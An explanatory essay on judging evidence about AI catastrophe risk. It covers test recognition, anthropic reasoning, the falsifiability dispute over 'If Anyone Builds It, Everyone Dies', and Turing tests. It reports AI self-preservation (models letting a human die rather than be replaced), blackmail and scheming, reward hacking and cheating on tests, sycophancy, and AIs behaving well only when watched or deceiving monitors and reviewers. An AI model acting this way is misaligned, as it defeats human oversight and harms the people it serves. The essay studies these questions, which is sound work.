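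Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model may learn from its training what tests look like without anyone intending it. In 2025 researchers asked leading models to sort transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best models did far better than chance, though not as well as people. Other researchers searched models' output for remarks that the model seemed to be in a test. In results from 2025 and 2026, such remarks appeared in around a tenth to more than half of conversations, depending on the model and how artificial the scenario was. These counts leave out any recognition that a model doesn't put into words.

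A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. To find out whether recognition changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to compare how it behaves when it recognises a test with how it behaves when it doesn't. Until they have done so, a cautious tester might count only the trials the model didn't recognise. If a model passes 3 million trials but recognises 99.9% of them, only 3,000 count, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. The tester also may not know which trials the model recognised.

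*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes a general limit: if two different inner structures would produce the same data, no amount of that data can show which one a system has. A trustworthy system and one that behaves well only in tests it recognises would get identical results in every test they both recognised, so more tests of the same kind wouldn't help. To tell the two apart, researchers need different evidence. They could build tests out of real tasks so that the system has nothing to recognise, watch what it does in ordinary use, or look for signs of recognition inside the model.

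### Catastrophes that leave no observers

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that humanity's survival so far is a misleading guide to how common extinction-level catastrophes are. If an asteroid had sterilised the Earth a million years ago, nobody would be here to find the crater. So everyone who checks the record will find no such catastrophe, whether such catastrophes are common or rare.

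They illustrate the argument with a volcanic eruption so large that people would have only a 10% chance of surviving it. Suppose the chance of such an eruption in a given period is P, and the chance of surviving one is Q. By Bayes's rule, the probability that there was an eruption, given that people are still here, is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, this comes to 0.05/0.55, or 1/11. Survivors would find signs of an eruption in about one period in eleven, although the true chance was one in two. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the true chance is 5.5 times the chance estimated from the record. As Q approaches zero, this ratio grows without limit. They infer that we should have no confidence in a historical estimate of the chance of an event that would certainly have killed everyone.

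In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues that this leaves out half of the evidence. The survivors know how many eruptions there were, but they also know that life has survived for a long time, which would be unlikely if deadly eruptions were common.

We can compare the two effects in a small example. Suppose the record covers eleven periods and shows one eruption, which people survived. The chance of an eruption in each period is either 1/2 or 1/11. If we take survival for granted, the record is about 3.9 times as likely if the chance is 1/2, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues point to. But people would survive all eleven periods only about 0.14% of the time if the chance were 1/2, compared with about 39% if it were 1/11, so survival is about 280 times as likely on the second hypothesis. Combining the two ratios favours 1/11 by about 72 to 1, so the observed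 frequency is a good guide in this example.

A defender of the original argument can reply that the survivors could not have observed anything else. If someone fishes with a net that has six-inch holes, catching no small fish is not evidence that the pond has few of them. Thomas answers that this depends on why the net has big holes. If someone designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is evidence that there are no small fish. In the same way, he argues, the fact that people still exist after so many periods is evidence that deadly eruptions are rare.

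Thomas adds an imaginary Martian, who would have existed whatever happened on Earth. The Martian could have seen the Earth destroyed, so she can clearly learn something from seeing that it wasn't. A person on Earth could know everything she knows about the Earth's history. Thomas sees no reason why the two should reach different conclusions just because one can say "I am the Martian" and the other can't. He admits that part of his reasoning is controversial, because philosophers disagree about how to treat evidence about who one is and how many observers there are.

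Researchers can sometimes avoid the dispute by using records that don't depend on our survival. Ćirković and colleagues accept that astronomers can estimate the risk from passing black holes by studying the stars around us. They also say that we can rarely learn much from deep history about dangers of human origin; that applies to AI whichever side is right about eruptions. The absence of deaths caused by a superintelligence is weak evidence about what one would do, mainly because no superintelligence has existed yet.

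### Evidence to use instead

When people can't test a whole system, they can test its parts. Suppose an AI agent could cause a disaster only if it attempted something harmful, an automatic monitor missed the attempt, and a human reviewer then approved it. If each of these events has at most a 1 in 100 chance of happening on a given task, and they are independent, the chance of all three happening is at most one in a million. About 300 trials in which an event never happens are enough to support its 1 in 100 limit, so testing the three parts might take 900 trials, instead of 3 million for the whole system.

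The saving depends entirely on these events being independent. If the agent attempts harm only when it has found a way to deceive both the monitor and the reviewer, every attempt will succeed, and the combined chance may be as high as 1 in 100, or 10,000 times the calculated figure. Weinberg had a similar worry about reactors. Engineers could test each component and multiply the failure rates, but nobody could prove that they had thought of every way a reactor could fail.

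Smaller or weaker versions can also provide evidence. Engineers test a model of a dam, biologists test mice, and AI researchers can test today's systems for behaviour that would be dangerous in a more capable one. They then have to show that the difference between the small case and the large one doesn't matter. *Radiation and Risk* (1995) warns that the effects of radiation vary so widely between species that animal data alone can't give reliable predictions. The difference between a current AI system and a superintelligence may matter even more, since a system that tends to seek escape from human control but is too weak to achieve it might behave just like one with no such tendency. Researchers can measure how a behaviour changes across several generations of systems. A steady trend would be better evidence than a single result, but it might not continue.

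The best substitute is sometimes a natural experiment. Before physicists switched on powerful particle colliders, some people worried that the collisions might create something that would destroy the Earth. Cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon and other bodies for billions of years, often with much more energy than collider collisions have, and those bodies are still there. The comparison is imperfect because anything a cosmic ray creates on the Moon would usually fly off at high speed, while a collider might create something slow enough to stay. Physicists therefore also looked at very dense stars, which would capture even fast particles. Nobody has found a similar natural experiment for superintelligence.

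Understanding how something works can support predictions about untested cases, if the understanding is complete enough. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, physicists expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual explosion was 15 megatons, and they had underestimated it because their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium. Researchers studying the inner workings of an AI system could make the same kind of mistake by correctly explaining one process that leads to deception and missing another.

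Developers can also change the system to make the question easier. A company that can't show its agent will never misuse a bank account can refuse to give the agent access to one. Littlewood and Strigini recommend favouring designs that make evidence easier to collect, and suggest setting less demanding requirements early in a system's life. In that case, they say, people should openly make a political decision about whether the remaining risk is acceptable, rather than claim more than the technical evidence supports.

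### When the argument may be wrong

All these substitutes depend on an argument that connects the evidence to the danger, and the argument may be flawed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why this matters so much when the estimated risk is tiny. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

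A safety report usually gives only the first probability on the right, the risk if its argument is sound. Suppose it gives a risk of one in a billion. The argument looks very good, so we put the chance of a serious flaw at one in a thousand. We also put the chance of a catastrophe, if there is a flaw, at one in a thousand. The second term is then one in a million, and the total risk is about 1,000 times the reported figure.

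A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw isn't pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. They also examined a safety analysis for an American collider that put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year. Its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the reported risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, a number too small for anyone's confidence in a physical theory to justify.

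The weak point in the calculation is the risk of disaster if the argument is flawed, and Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what value to give it. If that risk is only one in a billion, the original estimate was about right, but they ask anyone who uses such a low value to justify it. The obvious objection is that we could demand the same of someone who drops a pencil, since no argument that pencils are safe is infallible either. Ord and colleagues reply that we know of no way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out.

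A second argument helps most if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. When physicists considered the risk that the Large Hadron Collider might create a black hole, they first argued that it would quickly decay. They then argued that a black hole that didn't decay would probably keep its electric charge. In that case, cosmic rays would already have created similar black holes that got trapped in the Earth, and the Earth has survived. Finally, they argued from the survival of dense stars that even a stable, neutral black hole would grow too slowly to matter. All three arguments would have to fail before there was any danger. Ord and colleagues also recommend having other people repeat the calculations and setting up a rival team to argue that the danger is real.

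Their formula has less effect on most estimates of the risk from AI because, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out, the probabilities of disaster that people claim are far from tiny. If an argument gives a 10% risk, a one in a thousand chance that it is flawed hardly changes the total. The formula would matter a great deal if a developer claimed a risk of one in a billion. It also lowers estimates that are close to certain. Suppose an argument implies a 99% chance that superintelligence would kill everyone. If we think there is a 30% chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk would be 10% in that case, the total falls to about 72%.

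## Judging whether a theory is unfalsifiable or not yet tested

Some critics wouldn't bother to estimate how likely such an argument is to be flawed. They think a theory about superintelligence isn't worth taking seriously unless some observation could count against it.

### The charge

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the position of people who fear that AI will wipe out humanity "non-scientific". He asked what hypothesis they could test, what would falsify it, and how we would know that we were entering a danger zone. He said the only answer he usually got was that he couldn't prove the disaster wouldn't happen.

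He has money at stake. TIME reported that his fund backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least ten more in 2023. He accuses professional AI safety researchers of being paid to spread alarm. We can't tell whose argument is right from either his investments or his accusation.

Andreessen's questions also apply to his own forecast. He says that AI will not destroy the world, and only the destruction of the world could refute that. His reason is that AI isn't alive and so has no goals, any more than a toaster does. But *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reports that Yudkowsky and Soares say a chess engine "wants" to win only in the sense that it defends its pieces, lays traps and ends up winning. A program can have goals of that kind without being alive. Andreessen may be right if he means that programs have no feelings, but a program doesn't need feelings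 to beat us at chess.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu make a more careful version of the charge in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They run Mechanize, an AI company, and say their critics accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world, so they aren't neutral either. They criticise Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By their summary, the book claims that current training methods will give AIs preferences very different from ours, and that once these AIs are more powerful than we are, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

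Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory with evidence behind it. They don't ask to see a hostile superintelligence, which they admit would be unreasonable. They call a theory about machine learning "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about future superintelligences but no testable ones about earlier systems.

They also object to how Yudkowsky and Soares have treated new evidence. By their account, the two men did not foresee language models or how easy it would be to make such capable systems behave in a friendly way, and afterwards said that their theory had been compatible with both developments all along.

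### The defence

Yudkowsky had already answered a cruder version of the charge in a 2024 dialogue, *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*. In it, a spokesperson for an investment fund points out that everyone who has withdrawn money after two years got back 144% of what they put in. The spokesperson says that expecting the same for the next investors is empirical, and that expecting anything else is mere theory.

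An epistemologist replies that nobody has observed the next two years, so both forecasts need a theory that connects the past to the future. The manager may invest well, or he may run a Ponzi scheme, paying early investors with later investors' money. A swindler would also pay on time at first, because that attracts more money. We can't see whether the manager is honest, so we have to infer that from what we can see.

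The spokesperson then calls the epistemologist's theory unfalsifiable because it doesn't say when the fund will collapse. The epistemologist replies that if one person claims a coin always lands heads and another claims it is fair, the next toss has a 50% chance of refuting the first claim and no chance of refuting the second. But that doesn't make it wise to assume that every coin we find in the street always lands heads.

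Yudkowsky accepts that simple extrapolation is sometimes right. Physicists have measured the same mass for the electron for a century, and it would be silly to expect a different one next year. But he thinks an AI is more like the fund than the electron, because hidden causes produce its behaviour. He describes a sequence in which early models are too simple to think about harming us, and later ones talk about it until companies train them to stop. More capable models know what their testers want to see and show it to them, and the last ones harm us because they expect to win.

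Readers of the dialogue disagreed about whether anyone argues like the spokesperson. One reviewer looked for examples from 2024 and found none, while another thought the argument was common in public debate. Barnett and colleagues come close to this argument when they say that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. But they also offer a theory of why training should produce the behaviour that developers want, while the spokesperson offers no such theory for his fund.

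Another complaint is that nobody can predict what something much smarter than us will do. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, answers that we can't predict the chess engine Stockfish's moves, but we can predict that it will beat us. This is correct, and it shows that a theory can firmly predict an outcome while being vague about how it will happen. But we know Stockfish is trying to win, and people have watched it win many games. The prediction that an AI will get what it wants rules out very little until someone specifies what it wants. Yudkowsky and Soares say that almost anything it might want would be bad for us, and this is the claim their critics want them to test.

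### What Popper's criterion requires

The demand for falsifiability comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who proposed in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (first published in German in 1934) that a theory is scientific only if it rules out some possible observation. He admired Einstein's general theory of relativity because it predicted how much the sun's gravity would bend starlight, and astronomers could have measured a different amount during the eclipse of 1919. He contrasted it with the psychology of Alfred Adler. If one man pushes a child into the water to drown it and another gives his life trying to save it, a follower of Adler can say that both acted from a feeling of inferiority, the first to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the second to prove that he dared to attempt a rescue.

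Unlike Ayer, Popper wasn't offering a test of meaning. He thought an untestable idea could be true and could later become testable, as the idea of atoms did. So even if Andreessen is right that his opponents' position is unscientific by Popper's standard, it could still be correct.

The book's main claim is falsifiable in Popper's sense. "If anyone builds a superintelligence with current methods, everyone dies" has the same form as "all swans are white", and one such superintelligence that left people alive would refute it. By contrast, nobody could refute "someone will eventually build a safe superintelligence" just by waiting. However, the experiment that would test the book's claim is too dangerous to run, which explains why Barnett and colleagues wrote "functionally". Weinberg's trans-scientific questions are similarly impractical to test, but because of the size of the experiment rather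 than its danger.

The claim's wording could also let supporters avoid refutation. As Kraus quotes it, the claim covers superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques". If a friendly superintelligence appeared, supporters could say that the techniques had changed too much for it to count. Popper objected to rescuing a theory in this way. Yudkowsky and Soares could prevent it by saying beforehand which changes in technique would put a system outside the claim.

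### Coins and well-behaved machines

A theory is falsifiable by Popper's criterion if an observation could refute it, but evidence can count heavily against a theory without refuting it. The usual measure of how strongly an observation favors one hypothesis over a rival is the likelihood ratio, which is the observation's probability under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second.

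A single head can't refute "this coin is fair", but it favours "always heads" by 2 to 1, because a head is certain if the coin always lands heads and has a probability of one half if it is fair. Ten heads in a row have a probability of 1/1,024 if the coin is fair, so they favour "always heads" by 1,024 to 1. What we should then believe also depends on how likely each hypothesis was before the tosses. If only one coin in a million always lands heads, the odds that this coin is fair are still nearly 1,000 to 1 after ten heads, and about even after twenty.

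No run of heads can falsify the claim that a coin is fair, but a long enough run should make us give it up. Yudkowsky is right that being hard to falsify doesn't make a theory false. But evidence can still count against such a theory, as long as its supporters say how probable it makes each result.

Suppose one theory is that training gives AIs good motives, and another is that training gives them bad motives, which weak systems hide or have no chance to act on. If both theories predict that a weak system will behave well in 999 conversations out of 1,000, the likelihood ratio for a good conversation is 0.999/0.999, or 1, so even a billion good conversations would favour neither theory.

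But both theories then also give bad behaviour the same probability, 0.001. If a model tries to blackmail someone, that favours neither theory, unless the details fit one of them better. So Yudkowsky and Soares can't dismiss friendly conversations as worthless evidence and then count any misbehaviour as strong support.

Now suppose the theory of bad motives predicts misbehaviour in one conversation in 1,000, and the theory of good motives predicts it in one in 10,000. One incident favours bad motives by 10 to 1. Each conversation without an incident favours good motives very slightly, and it takes about 2,560 of them to cancel one incident. In this case friendly conversations do matter, and the conclusion depends on how often incidents happen. Barnett and colleagues say incidents are rare. For this to count as evidence, they would need to say how often incidents would happen if their own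 theory were right, and how often if Yudkowsky and Soares were right.

When the likelihood ratio is 1, only our prior beliefs can separate the theories. Barnett and colleagues imagine a coworker who brings in home-made cookies. He may be generous or planning to poison everyone, and the cookies look the same either way. We eat them because we know from experience that poisoners are rare. Yudkowsky also relies on experience when he distrusts the fund, since he knows that hardly anyone earns 20% every year. Nobody has comparable experience of superintelligences, so we can't count past cases to decide which story is the better comparison.

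### What else a test assumes

If a theory predicts something that doesn't happen, its supporters can sometimes reasonably blame another assumption. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that physicists never test a hypothesis by itself, because they also rely on assumptions about their instruments and the rest of physics. The philosopher W. V. Quine extended this to all our knowledge in 1951, and philosophers now call it the Duhem-Quine thesis.

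Astronomers in the 1840s knew that Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and dropped the assumption that they had found all the planets. He calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the theory's predictions, and he later proposed a planet called Vulcan to explain the difference. Nobody found Vulcan, and in 1915 Einstein explained the orbit with a new theory of gravity.

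Barnett and colleagues' argument that we rarely catch AIs plotting to kill everyone also depends on the extra assumption that an AI with bad motives would already be plotting where we could see it. S.K., a user of the LessWrong forum who answered their essay point by point, denies this. He says no known model could survive without people or take over, so it would gain nothing by trying.

This reply is reasonable, but as with Le Verrier's proposals, the added assumption could prove right, like Neptune, or wrong, like Vulcan. Researchers can test it separately by giving a model what looks like a real opportunity. Anthropic constructed a scenario in which several models chose to let a human die rather than be replaced, and Yudkowsky and Soares include it in their evidence. Sceptics can respond with their own added assumption, that the models would act differently outside a fictional scenario.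 A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay complained that people ask for demonstrations and then dismiss them as toy examples.

### Predicting and accommodating

Since anyone can save a theory by changing an assumption, we need a way to tell good changes from bad ones. Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who worked with Popper, proposed one in 1970. He thought we should judge a series of theories, which he called a research programme, rather than one theory at a time. A programme has a "hard core" that its supporters won't give up and a "protective belt" of other assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. It is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these come true. It is degenerating if they only explain what people have already seen. Adding Neptune was progressive because astronomers could use it to predict where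 to look for the planet.

A successful prediction supports a theory more than an explanation made after the result is known. Suppose an experiment has eight possible results, and one theory gives a particular result a 90% chance beforehand. A second theory is so flexible that it fits all eight equally well, so it gives each a 12.5% chance. If the predicted result occurs, it favours the first theory by about 7 to 1, even though supporters of the second can explain it afterwards.

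By Lakatos's standard, Barnett and colleagues are accusing Yudkowsky and Soares of running a degenerating programme. Defenders sometimes reply that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both men work, correctly predicted how modern AI would go wrong. Another reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay disputes this for reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted. A 1998 paper, published before MIRI existed, described a simulated cyclist that learned to ride in circles because it was rewarded for riding towards a target but not penalised for riding away from it. In 2004 other researchers described a Lego robot that was supposed to follow a track but learned to drive back and forth along one straight part.

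Reward hacking can still be useful evidence. Astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for more than fifty years when Einstein explained it. The anomaly still supported his theory, because he hadn't adjusted the theory to fit it and Newton's theory couldn't explain it. But engineers who expect AI to be safe also expect some reward hacking, so observing it gives little reason to favor MIRI's view over theirs.

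Barnett and colleagues' own view also has a short track record. They say that models became dramatically more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, noticed problems and fixed them. If that trend continued, later models should behave even better. Yet the later GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often in METR's tests. This is one measure of one model, and Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking as a plausible future risk, so they could explain the result, but only after the fact.

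Lakatos thought people could keep working on a degenerating programme, since it might recover, but that they should admit its record. Neither side of this dispute has kept a record that an outsider could easily check.

### What each theory rules out

Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of behaviour that they say fit a theory of "alien drives": Claude Opus 4 blackmailing and scheming, several models choosing to let a human die in Anthropic's scenario, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on programming tasks, Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", ChatGPT flattering its users, and chatbots driving people to delusion or suicide. They contrast this theory with the theory that making AIs nice is easy.

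Barnett and colleagues answer that all of these are distinctly human, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a person. They conclude that the list supports a theory of "human drives" instead.

"Human drives" rules out very little. People have done almost every bad thing a chatbot could do in writing, so a supporter could call nearly any misbehaviour human. "Alien drives" also rules out little if it covers every departure from helpfulness. S.K. suggests better examples, such as GPT-4o developing a persona obsessed with spirals and telling users to post messages about it on Reddit. He also points out that Grok became MechaHitler after an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and that almost no ordinary person would react to such an instruction that way. A defender of human drives could still cite cults and their symbols as human precedents. The two sides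 would have to agree on what counts as alien before seeing the next model's behaviour, and perhaps have judges who didn't know either theory classify it.

Even clear evidence that AIs have human drives wouldn't show that superintelligence was safe. S.K. says that making an AI with human drives behave well might be no easier than stopping Germans from supporting the Nazis. Barnett and colleagues say that if we would accept superintelligent humans, we should accept AIs that are morally similar to them, but some of their readers would accept neither.

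#### Does training produce what developers want?

The two theories differ more clearly on how training shapes motives. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which selected our ancestors for having surviving offspring and produced people who like ice cream. That taste would have been hard to predict, and they think developers will find it just as hard to predict what a trained AI will want.

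Barnett and colleagues think evolution is the wrong comparison. Evolution can change only the genome, which contains very little of the information in an adult brain. Gradient descent, the method developers use to train AI models, adjusts every connection in the network. Barnett and colleagues think this is more like how a child learns. A child who grows up where everyone considers lending money at interest immoral will very probably agree, and they conclude that with AI, too, we do get what we train for.

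One reader replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that adjusting every connection isn't the same as controlling it. Developers choose a fairly simple rule for scoring the model's output, and the training method uses that rule to adjust the connections. The rule is short enough that a genome could contain something like it. S.K. adds that societies have taught people for centuries that sex outside marriage is wrong, with limited success.

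The two sides of this dispute make different predictions about existing systems. If Barnett and colleagues are right, researchers who know what a model learned from should be able to predict its behaviour in new kinds of situation, and their predictions should stay good as models improve. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, those predictions should often fail in ways nobody expected. Neither result would prove whether superintelligence would kill us, but either would make one step of the argument more or less likely, which is more than Andreessen thought possible.

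### One try

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that tests on weaker systems may never be enough. In their account, an AI is at first too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, but past some point it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their methods only before that point, but the methods have to work on the first try after it.

Barnett and colleagues reply that most technologies improve gradually, and that there is a wide range between an AI that can do nothing and one that can take over the world. They give Microsoft as an example of something in between, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't wipe out humanity. They expect AIs to pass through a similar stage, in which AIs can resist control in some circumstances but not others and people have time to notice and correct problems. Kraus also thinks Yudkowsky and Soares don't make clear why they expect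 a sharp break between AIs we can safely study and the first ones that could defeat us.

A sudden jump in ability would make the problem worse, but the argument holds without one. Even if AI improves slowly, some system will be the first that could succeed if it tried, provided anyone builds such systems. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AIs to captive dragons. If the dragons plan to attack when fully grown, it doesn't help that they grow slowly. Kraus reports another of their comparisons, in which engineers send a spacecraft to Mars after testing it only on Earth.

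Gradual growth helps if dangerous systems reveal themselves early. Suppose that an AI with bad motives has a 90% chance of making a clumsy attempt to seize power during the intermediate stage, and that a safe AI never would. If we watch carefully through the whole stage and see no attempt, that favours "safe" by 10 to 1. If the chance of an early attempt is only 10%, seeing none favours "safe" by only 1.1 to 1. If an AI with bad motives would always wait until it could win, seeing no early attempt is no evidence that the AI is safe.

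Barnett and colleagues therefore need a reason to think that dangerous systems would be impatient or careless. One possible reason is that the systems' ability to hide their motives will also develop gradually, so some will try and fail. Yudkowsky and Soares need a reason to think that companies won't learn from those failures. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky argues that companies will train away the visible signs and leave the motives in place. Researchers could study this now by giving a model a bad habit, training it to stop showing the habit in tests, and checking whether the habit comes back elsewhere.

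S.K. uses the forecast *AI 2027* to show how iteration could fail. In its story, a company improves its AI step by step, but nobody notices that one generation has bad motives, because the AI no longer reasons in readable language. The story identifies something we can watch for, though it isn't evidence that this failure will happen. S.K. notes that the forecast's writers would be more optimistic if AIs still did most of their reasoning in honest English.

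The September 2026 version of the podcast study suggests that this dispute extends well beyond the book. LeCun and Yampolskiy both considered human extinction unacceptable. Truong and colleagues traced their disagreement to three questions: whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, whether other AIs could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures is evidence about dangers that allow no second chance. Four further disagreements depended on the question of speed. Observing how quickly AI improves bears directly on that question, but not on whether a dangerous system would wait.

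### Evidence for physics that nobody can test

Physicists have had a similar argument about string theory, which describes particles as tiny vibrating strings. To see the strings directly, they would probably need a collider with roughly a million billion times the energy of the Large Hadron Collider. In *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013), the philosopher Richard Dawid argued that physicists can still have some reason to trust the theory.

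He gave three kinds of indirect support. Physicists have looked hard for another theory that does the same job and haven't found one. String theory has also explained things it wasn't designed to explain. It began as a theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together and turned out to include gravity. Finally, earlier theories in particle physics with similar advantages passed experimental tests. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, trusted the prediction for decades and found the particle in 2012.

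Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger showed in 2015 how a failure to find alternatives can raise a theory's probability. Suppose we think a theory is equally likely to have few or many possible rivals. If it has a 50% chance of being right when there are few and a 5% chance when there are many, its overall chance is 27.5%. Physicists then search for a rival and find none. If such a search fails 90% of the time when there are few rivals and 30% of the time when there are many, the chance that there are few rises from 50% to 75%, and the theory's chance of being right rises to about 39%. But if the problem is so hard that the search would fail 90% of the time in either case, the theory's chance stays at 27.5%.

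The physicists George Ellis and Joe Silk objected in *Nature* in 2014 that relaxing the demand for tests would damage science and public trust in it. Carlo Rovelli, who works on a rival approach to gravity, argued that Dawid's word "confirmation" was misleading, because philosophers use it for anything that raises a theory's probability, even slightly, while most people take it to mean the theory is well established. Rovelli also thought string theory showed the danger of relying on such arguments, because many of its supporters had expected the Large Hadron Collider to find a family of new particles, and it hadn't. Dawid replies that he never meant indirect support to replace experiments, and that a research tradition's past success is something we observe.

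Dawid's reasoning doesn't carry over easily to superintelligence. String theory has to agree with both quantum mechanics and relativity, and few theories can do that. A verbal theory of what AIs will want has far fewer constraints, and Barnett and colleagues have already proposed a rival. The theory does connect several things that look separate, since an AI with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being shut down, gain resources and hide its plans. But Yudkowsky and others developed it with these dangers in mind, so they aren't the kind of surprise Dawid describes.

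Past success is the hardest to assess. Andreessen makes an argument of this type against his opponents when he says that every important new technology has caused a moral panic, citing an archive of failed warnings about technologies from electric lighting to the internet. In notes on the essay, Alan Jacobs asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted a technology's bad effects and, if so, where those people are in the archive. We can't learn how often warnings fail from a list of failures alone. The theory of Yudkowsky and Soares also needs a fuller record, with the predictions, right and wrong, that its supporters wrote down about weaker systems before anyone built those systems.

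## Writing questions that can be resolved

Predictions on such a record are useful only if both sides can later agree on which ones came true. The mathematician Alan Turing faced this problem when he considered whether machines can think. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) called that question "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He also declined to settle it by how people commonly use the word "think", which would be like taking a Gallup poll, and instead replaced the question with a game that has a result.

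### Turing's game

Turing began with a game in which an interrogator puts written questions to a man and a woman in another room and has to decide which is the woman. The man tries to be picked, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing proposed giving the man's part to a machine and asking whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In what most people now call the Turing test, the interrogator talks to a machine and a person, who both claim to be human, and has to pick the person.

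Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the machine from the human after five minutes of questioning. He admitted that people would disagree about whether the game was a good substitute for the original question of whether machines can think. He also saw that the game might be unfair to machines. A machine might think in its own way and still lose, just as a man pretending to be a machine would soon be given away by his slow arithmetic. Turing replied that we needn't worry about this objection if a machine wins.

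Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the game with language models in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, first released in 2025. They recruited 126 students and 158 online workers, who took turns as the interrogator and as the human witness. Each interrogator used a split screen to chat with a person and an AI system for up to five minutes. The researchers gave some models only brief instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human, and told others to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They also included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. The table shows how often interrogators judged the AI to be the human over 1,023 games.

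| AI system | Students | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Which systems passed depends on the threshold. Turing's forecast amounts to a machine winning at least 30% of the time, and by that standard GPT-4.5 and LLaMa passed overall even without the persona. Jones and Bergen required interrogators to do no better than chance, and only the versions with the persona met that standard in both groups. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), Jones and Bergen had used an easier game in which interrogators talked to one witness at a time. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in at most 49.7% of games, and real people in 66%.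 GPT-4 therefore passed Turing's threshold and roughly matched chance, but was judged human less often than people were.

Five minutes isn't long, so the researchers repeated the three-party game with 15-minute conversations. Interrogators picked GPT-5 over the person 59% of the time and LLaMa 56% of the time. Expert interrogators with several hours might still do better. The persona raises another doubt, because the researchers supplied part of the skill the game was meant to test. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, and that developers could train a model to behave this way without such instructions.

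It is harder to say what the game measures. Turing imagined interrogators asking for sonnets, sums and chess moves, but the interrogators in this study made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the best clues that a witness was human, so a machine that displayed superhuman mathematical ability would probably lose. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

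GPT-4.5's 73% is also odd for an imitation. Interrogators could have found the real person 73% of the time by picking the witness who seemed less human, but with a perfect imitation they could only have guessed. Jones and Bergen reply that some real people also seem more human than others. They don't think the test settles questions about intelligence, and someone who believes chatbots only mimic thought can accept all the results in the table.

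### Replacing "AGI" with a list

Forecasters have replaced "AGI" in much the same way as Turing replaced "think". Metaculus is a website where people forecast the answers to questions that have resolution criteria, the written rules for declaring a question answered. An early version of Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* required a single system to do four things that a typical college-educated person could do easily:

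- pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver prize in the Loebner contest for chatbots
- score at least 90% on a test of working out what pronouns refer to
- match the 75th percentile of students in the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play

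Metaculus now calls such a system "weakly general AI". It has a separate question about the first "general" AI system, which has to pass a two-hour Turing test involving text, images and audio, with judges who ask difficult questions. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* uses the same criteria. (Manifold is a prediction market where people bet with play money.)

Precise conditions can exclude a system for reasons that have little to do with its ability. A model trained on much of the internet may have seen more than ten SAT exams, and would then fail the third condition however good it was at mathematics. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet on "no" because of Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a single system. Adding conditions also makes a "yes" less likely. A system with an independent 80% chance of meeting each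 of four conditions would have a 41% chance of meeting them all.

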